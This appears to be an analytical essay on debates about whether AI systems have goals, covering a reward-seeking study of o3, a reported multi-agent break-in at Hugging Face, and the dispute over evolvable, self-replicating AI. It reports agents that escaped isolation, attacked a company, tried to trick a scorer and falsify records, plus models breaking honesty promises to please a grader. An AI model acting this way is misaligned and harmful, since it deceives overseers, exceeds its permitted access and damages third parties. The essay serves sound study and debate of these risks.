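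The reader's last reply is hard to answer. If a model can be said to care about anything, such as getting an answer right, then it cares in the same sense about avoiding a shutdown that would stop it from answering. Boudry's point about wording counts against a fixed drive to survive, but if a small change in the instructions can turn obedience into resistance, developers can't rely on the obedience.

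### Learning to please the grader

Role-play is a less convincing explanation for a finding that researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in July 2026. They wanted to know whether training teaches a model to do what its developers intend or whatever the grader rewards. A model that has learned either one behaves the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

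Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by making the grader and the developers seem to disagree. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader liked a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI systems behave, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate.

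The researchers then compared how often the two copies used the style. In its simplest form, their measure is *R*₁ − *R*₂, where *R*₁ is the rate for the copy trained to believe that the grader likes the style and *R*₂ is the rate for the copy trained to believe that the leadership does. A positive number means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the leadership's. They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

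They went on to test versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model could keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to finish a task. These were the rates at which it broke the promise:

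| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions of o3 lacked the safety training that companies normally add before release. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some other feature of the documents skewed the results. They stress that a model may follow the grader when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation, which fits Boudry's view that an AI system's goals depend on context.

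The study doesn't suggest that o3 wants to survive, but it contradicts Boudry's statement that these systems don't want anything "beyond what has been programmed into them". Nobody programmed o3 to put the grader ahead of OpenAI's leadership, yet it did so more and more as a side effect of training for ability. The study also shows a weakness in his rule against resisting shutdown. A model that follows the grader will obey the rule as long as it expects the grader to notice and object if it doesn't. When no grader is present, the model loses the reason it had to do what the developers wanted.

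### The break-in at Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

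Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automatic scorer would judge them, so that they could trick it into passing them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, about 60 had this as their primary motive, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because AI agents sorted the attackers by their written reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. The sorting agents also ran on one of the two models involved in the attack.

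This mostly supports Boudry's claim about motives. Several agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. One that could have worked for much longer hesitated to stop, because that would forfeit its chance of passing. When the others pressed it, it agreed because it had little chance left: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Unlike HAL, which begged for its life, this agent was willing to stop once it saw little use in continuing.

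Russell's robot would reason in much the same way. It stays on only to fetch coffee, so it has no reason to stay on once there is none left to fetch. A reader who discussed the *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong described the agents as working back from "a not especially interesting goal", which was to pass the task. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, since a dull goal led the agents to seek access and resources that nobody had offered them. It doesn't explain why many agents also helped others at no benefit to themselves. One researcher suggested that they might have learned this from training in which they had to collaborate.

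The incident is much stronger evidence against the idea that machines without a survival instinct are safe. Boudry had told a critic that the model in the blackmail test was only generating text, and wasn't forming plans or keeping track of consequences over time. The agents in July made plans and divided up the work for days, and they targeted a real company. The project also didn't depend on any one agent lasting. The agent that set up the main message board passed its research on to another with more time left, and the work continued. Boudry finds the absence of a lasting entity reassuring, but a group of short-lived agents can evidently pursue an aim without one.

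The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. They had no stake in their own replication, but they were trying to mislead the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This makes a plot against humanity an unlikely explanation, though the effect on Hugging Face was the same.

Two readers raised the break-in under *What Does AI Want?*, which Boudry had published before the investigators reported. His fullest answer to such objections is his reply to a persistent critic of the HAL essay, where he grants that an AI system can cause havoc, and even kill somebody, without wanting to do anything bad. For the same reason, the essay warns against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. But he argues that taking over the world against determined human resistance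 would require long-term planning, stable aims across many situations and self-preservation. He would be willing to say that such a system had real goals, but he doesn't believe that greater intelligence would bring them automatically.

That is a reasonable position, but even if these traits don't appear automatically, companies can build them in. Customers benefit from agents that plan for the long term and don't give up when they meet an obstacle. OpenAI called the research model behind about 95% of the agents a "highly-persistent internal model". These agents were still a long way from taking over the world. When Hugging Face cut off the last of them, at least two noted that their access no longer worked and decided to wait. However, OpenAI says that agents went on compromising its own systems after that.

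## Precaution, pauses and self-replicating AI: the 2026 dispute

On 20 April 2026, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published their warning about evolvable AI in PNAS. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry helped create the theory of major transitions in evolution, the rare moments when life reorganised at a deeper level. Boudry replied with an essay in May, a commentary in PNAS on 2 July and another essay later that month. The two sides agree on a good deal, including a ban. They disagree mainly about how close the danger is and how much certainty is needed before acting.

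### Breeders and ecosystems

The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints the paper's abstract, which defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper describes two ways this might happen.

In the breeder scenario, people set the test and control which variants reproduce. Developers already work like this with systems such as Promptbreeder, which improves a language model's instructions through repeated variation and selection. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a detailed summary of the paper, also mentions AutoML-Zero, which started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core machine learning ideas.

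In the ecosystem scenario, nobody selects the variants, and they spread if they persist, grab resources or get around restrictions. The classic case is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Copying took a lot of computing resources, so parasites evolved that skipped some of the steps and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts evolved resistance, other parasites began to exploit the first ones, and cheats invaded groups of cooperating programs, all without Ray having programmed any of this behaviour.

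The authors use biology to argue that such systems could do harm without being clever or hostile. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals, which are far more intelligent than it is. Cyanobacteria released oxygen that made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life, without any hostility towards them. AI might also evolve faster than either. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could work out what it needs in order to spread and then find the code, much as bacteria borrow genes from one another.

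By The Brighter Side of News' account, the paper is fairly careful. It describes current self-improving systems as largely confined to sandboxes (closed test environments), says that no known agent can fully self-replicate, and rates the breeder scenario as less likely to end in catastrophe. Szathmáry is less careful in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, where he warns of a transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

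### How close is uncontrolled selection?

Boudry named his reply after the enchanted brooms in Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which multiply when the apprentice chops them with an axe. He welcomes the paper because he thinks most people who worry about AI neglect evolution, the one process known to produce selfish creatures. On Substack he calls the rival argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative", while in the Quillette version he says more mildly that it rests on contested assumptions. He agrees with the three scientists that nobody should let AI systems evolve blindly in the wild.

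They disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, the most advanced system the paper discusses. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. Successful agents can produce further offspring, and because the agents write code, the system also gets better at improving itself. The trio see this as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose both sets of programming tasks, so people still decide what counts as success. Claude, with whom he discussed the papers, compared the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

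He is right that people set the test. But an agent that passes by a trick its designers overlooked also leaves descendants, so choosing the test doesn't give people full control over what they breed. The two scenarios may also be closer than his comparison suggests. According to the paper, deployment policy is what still limits open-ended evolution. If so, somebody could take the last step without any further scientific advance, by giving such a system internet access and letting it keep whatever earns money.

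The trio's main objection to the comparison with farm animals is that breeders selected for traits like milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas AI companies select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI do so. Boudry answers with his example of chess computers, which has the same weakness here as in the essay on HAL. The meek dogs in his paper with Friederich would have been a better answer. AI companies select for ability and docility together, and what matters is whether docility keeps up with ability. *Evolving AI* (2026), a post on the NeuroLogica blog, points out that humanity has never bred an animal more intelligent than itself, so the history of domestication can't settle this.

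Two Indian researchers have suggested a way to make the argument about distance less a matter of taste. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, would have regulators check a system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has some way of varying them, such as rewriting its own code.
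- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, the market or success at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has the middle three. It lacks free access to the outside world, and it reproduces only inside an experiment that people run. This supports Boudry's view that it isn't feral, but also the trio's view that such systems have come closer. Rana and Singh would forbid agents from renting computers or deploying themselves unsupervised, and would require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry. Rules like these would make Boudry's distinction between breeding and blind selection much easier to enforce.

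### What happens after an escape?

Boudry accepts the trio's warning that attempts to wipe out feral AI would favour the systems that are hardest to kill. The trio conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be, in their institute's words, "absolute and complete". Boudry expects a long arms race that neither side wins.

Imperfect control can still make dangerous variants rarer, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an escaped system makes *R* copies of itself, on average, before somebody deletes it, and each copy does the same. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) copies, counting the first. For *R* = 0.8 that is five copies, four of them new. If 1 new copy in 1,000 has a change that lets it spread faster than defenders can delete it, one such variant appears about every 250 escapes. If better defences reduce *R* to 0.5,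 one appears about every 1,000 escapes.

So imperfect control can be well worth having. But the calculation assumes that useful changes are rare, as they are when they arise by chance. If the systems can redesign themselves, and 1 new copy in 100 has such a change, about 25 escapes are enough at *R* = 0.8. Boudry doesn't address this part of the trio's argument, which also gives him a strong reason to want few escapes.

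Boudry cites the record of computer viruses as evidence that defenders can cope. When a reader asked how feral software could get, given that somebody owns every processor, he called viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment". He wrote that they have been in the wild since the 1980s, constantly mutating, and that civilisation is still standing. This is reassuring about self-copying software in general. But Boudry and Friederich write in their own paper that most computer viruses don't mutate. If the paper is right, the experiment has mostly tested software that copies itself without mutating.

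He also argues in *What Does AI Want?* that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly. But a species can survive a disaster that kills most of its members. Myxomatosis killed nearly every rabbit it infected when it first spread through Australia in 1950, and there are still plenty of rabbits. Parasites also show restraint partly because they need living hosts. Feral AI would need people too, as long as people run the power stations and repair the computers, but cyanobacteria show what can happen when a spreading organism has no use for its victims.

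Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, which is an awkward precedent for his view. He replies that those animals were dumb, whereas feral AI would face well-behaved AI on the human side. His optimism therefore depends on the defenders having AI systems that are very capable and trustworthy.

### The "Wuhan moment"

The most heated part of the exchange concerns the original paper's question of whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry found this overblown. He argued that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved for hundreds of millions of years to infect animals, whereas AI has always been under human control.

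In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that Boudry misread them in his commentary. They agree that the virus had evolved in the wild, and that AI may be only at the first steps. They meant that people had known "all conceivable routes" to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that virologists would agree, since many expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. Unless the virus escaped from a laboratory, he thinks regulation could have done little beyond measures such as banning markets in exotic animals, which would only have lowered the risk.

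He has the stronger case on the history. But lowering a risk is what most safety rules do, and he calls that particular ban sensible. He adds that it will be very hard to predict which kinds of feral AI would cause trouble. That is a reason to ban the release of anything that copies itself, as both sides want, rather than write rules for particular kinds of system.

Boudry is also inconsistent about how much evolution would make AI dangerous. In the essay on the brooms, a drive for dominance can arise from "thousands of generations" of blind selection, but by July he was writing of millions. Either number would take animals a very long time, but software can copy itself in minutes or less, so comparing how many years viruses and AI have had is of little use.

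### New evidence in the reply

Boudry's commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. They responded by citing two recent experiments. In one, AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so. In the other, they broke into computers through security flaws and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that such copying isn't yet evolution, but they say it allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

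Boudry doesn't discuss either experiment in *What Does AI Want?*, although they are the most concrete evidence in the reply. He could fairly have said that copying is only one requirement, and that the copies would still have to vary and survive for many generations while people tried to delete them. But the experiments remove an obstacle that the trio's own paper had still listed in April.

Boudry does answer the trio's argument that the evaluation of complex AI is "phenotypic", meaning that developers can judge a system only by how it behaves and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. He says this is probably true and not without risk, but that it was also true of dog breeding. He and Friederich had made a similar point about potatoes.

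The comparison shows that selection on behaviour can work, but the trio were worried about rare failures, which are hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a single failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 perfect tests, it might still fail 3 times in 10,000. A dog with that failure rate would bite somebody occasionally, but an AI system that handles a billion requests a day could fail 300,000 times a day, even if the tests resemble real use. The trio probably overstate their case when they call the problem inevitable, since they also recommend more research into what happens inside AI systems.

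### The case against precaution

Müller and colleagues' case for acting now rests on the precautionary principle. They quote the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which is limited to serious or irreversible damage and to "cost-effective measures". Boudry objects that the principle covers the dangers of a new technology but not the dangers of doing without it. He gives three examples, some stronger than others.

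He says that excessive caution about nuclear energy caused billions of tonnes of avoidable emissions and tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. The two figures are consistent with each other. Generating a terawatt-hour of electricity from coal releases about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide and, on a widely used estimate for Europe, causes about 25 deaths. Coal power that emits a billion tonnes would therefore cause roughly 25,000 deaths, and would generate as much electricity as Germany's reactors would in about seven years at their 2010 output. It is harder to say how much of the harm to blame on precaution, because reactors were also expensive and some would have replaced gas, which is much cleaner than coal.

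Boudry blames "the ban" on Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. There was no single ban, though opponents and regulators did delay the rice. The Philippine government approved it in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Precaution explains only part of the delay, because the first version supplied too little vitamin A and breeders struggled with yields.

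His third example wrongly includes the United Kingdom with Denmark among the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. Denmark did so in March 2021 over fears of blood clots, and many countries followed, but the United Kingdom continued its rollout and advised younger adults to take a different vaccine. Boudry is right that COVID caused far more clots overall. But the vaccine did cause a rare and dangerous kind, so the British response looks like the weighing of risks and benefits that he recommends.

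He chose all three cases because caution did harm in them, so they would be a selective sample even if each were flawless. With asbestos and leaded petrol, too little caution did harm. In his examples, people were also already dying from something the new technology could help prevent, such as coal smoke or COVID, so delay led to deaths. That may be true of AI that finds new medicines, but it is hard to think of anyone who would die for lack of an AI system that copies itself across the internet.

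Boudry's demand to weigh both sides can be written as a rule: restrict a technology if *pL* > *C*, where *p* is how much the restriction lowers the chance of a disaster, *L* is the loss in that disaster, and *C* is what people give up. People would give up so little under a ban on self-replicating agents that the ban passes even if *p* is tiny, so Boudry can support it and still reject the precautionary principle. The Rio wording also takes *C* into account, since it specifies cost-effective measures. The trio go further than Rio by saying that the only acceptable course is to address the risks according to the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. That standard leaves out *p*, and somebody can nearly always find an expert with a worse scenario.

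Boudry then concedes much of what he had disputed. He notes that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts an "anti-catastrophe principle" for risks that are truly terrible and irreversible. Boudry seems to accept it too, and the trio's argument needs little more. He still doubts that the experts who foresee a catastrophe understand goals and motives, and the trio's reply does little to remove that doubt. They find it alarming that their own "intuition" converges with Hendrycks's, but they had read Hendrycks and built on his paper, so the agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

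### Regulation and a pause

Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. In the essay on the brooms, he adds that people must actively prevent the conditions that would let AI go feral. According to The Brighter Side of News, the trio want a longer list of measures: human approval for every step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself, a reviewed record of changes that one model can pass to another, routine tests for deception, licences, audits and staged releases. Boudry supports their safety measures against self-replicating AI but doesn't discuss them individually. He doesn't say whether he would restrict models that anyone can download and modify, where a ban would be hardest to enforce.

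The trio also want developers to confine evolving systems to a sandbox until they understand the results. *Evolving AI* asks whether such a system might trick its users into letting it out. The agents in July got around their isolation without having to persuade anybody.

A pause is a much broader measure. According to van der Hoeven's *Tech researchers*, an open letter in March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to agree on safety protocols. The trade publication Computable named Steels among the letter's supporters, so he was calling for restraint three years before the PNAS paper.

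Boudry takes no explicit position on a pause in his essays on AI, and he doesn't discuss the letter. He criticises the *AI 2040* scenario for depicting AI systems as agents with drives, but he doesn't criticise its proposal to delay superintelligence. In his book, he argues against slowing progress in general, but he makes enough exceptions for AI that readers can't infer his position on a pause.

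### Two other Flemish views

Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher at KU Leuven, takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Lauwaert (2025) opens his Dutch-language book with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. The letter reported that work by Enrico Fermi and Leó Szilárd might soon make uranium an important source of energy, and it called for vigilance and, if necessary, quick government action. A second epigraph says that successful AI could be the greatest event in human history, and also the last.

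Szilárd also appears at the end of the PNAS paper, which recalls that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on the same day that Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Boudry concedes that it would be foolish to call self-replicating AI moonshine. His own example from nuclear physics is the reactors that frightened people refused to build, while the paper's is a discovery that an eminent expert failed to foresee. Neither precedent shows how likely an AI catastrophe is, but Rutherford's mistake is a good reason not to rely on anyone's confidence that it is far away.

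In *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat*, a Dutch-language analysis for the Flemish investigative site Apache, Jan Walraven (2026) argues that a focus on hypothetical risks makes people lose sight of the real damage. He describes a sequence in which an insider predicts the apocalypse, chief executives plead for a slower race, and the heads of the AI companies end up at the White House making vague agreements to regulate themselves. He writes that, according to AI scientists, people should not fear a superintelligence that escapes control and exterminates humanity. Some AI scientists do say this, but Steels and Hendrycks, who are also AI scientists, disagree.

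Boudry and Walraven are both unimpressed by talk of superintelligence but agree on little else. Walraven blames the race between AI companies for current harm, while Boudry counts on competition to make AI better behaved. A reader of the essay on the brooms raised a concern close to Walraven's, suggesting that selection acts on a person and an AI system together, so harmful combinations could spread long before any AI is independent. Boudry agreed, but said that people with tools are nothing new and that societies have always developed defences against those who misuse them. He mentioned scams and deepfakes, where he sees detection improving along with the fakes. This offers some reassurance about the long run but does little to help people who lose their savings to scams in the meantime.
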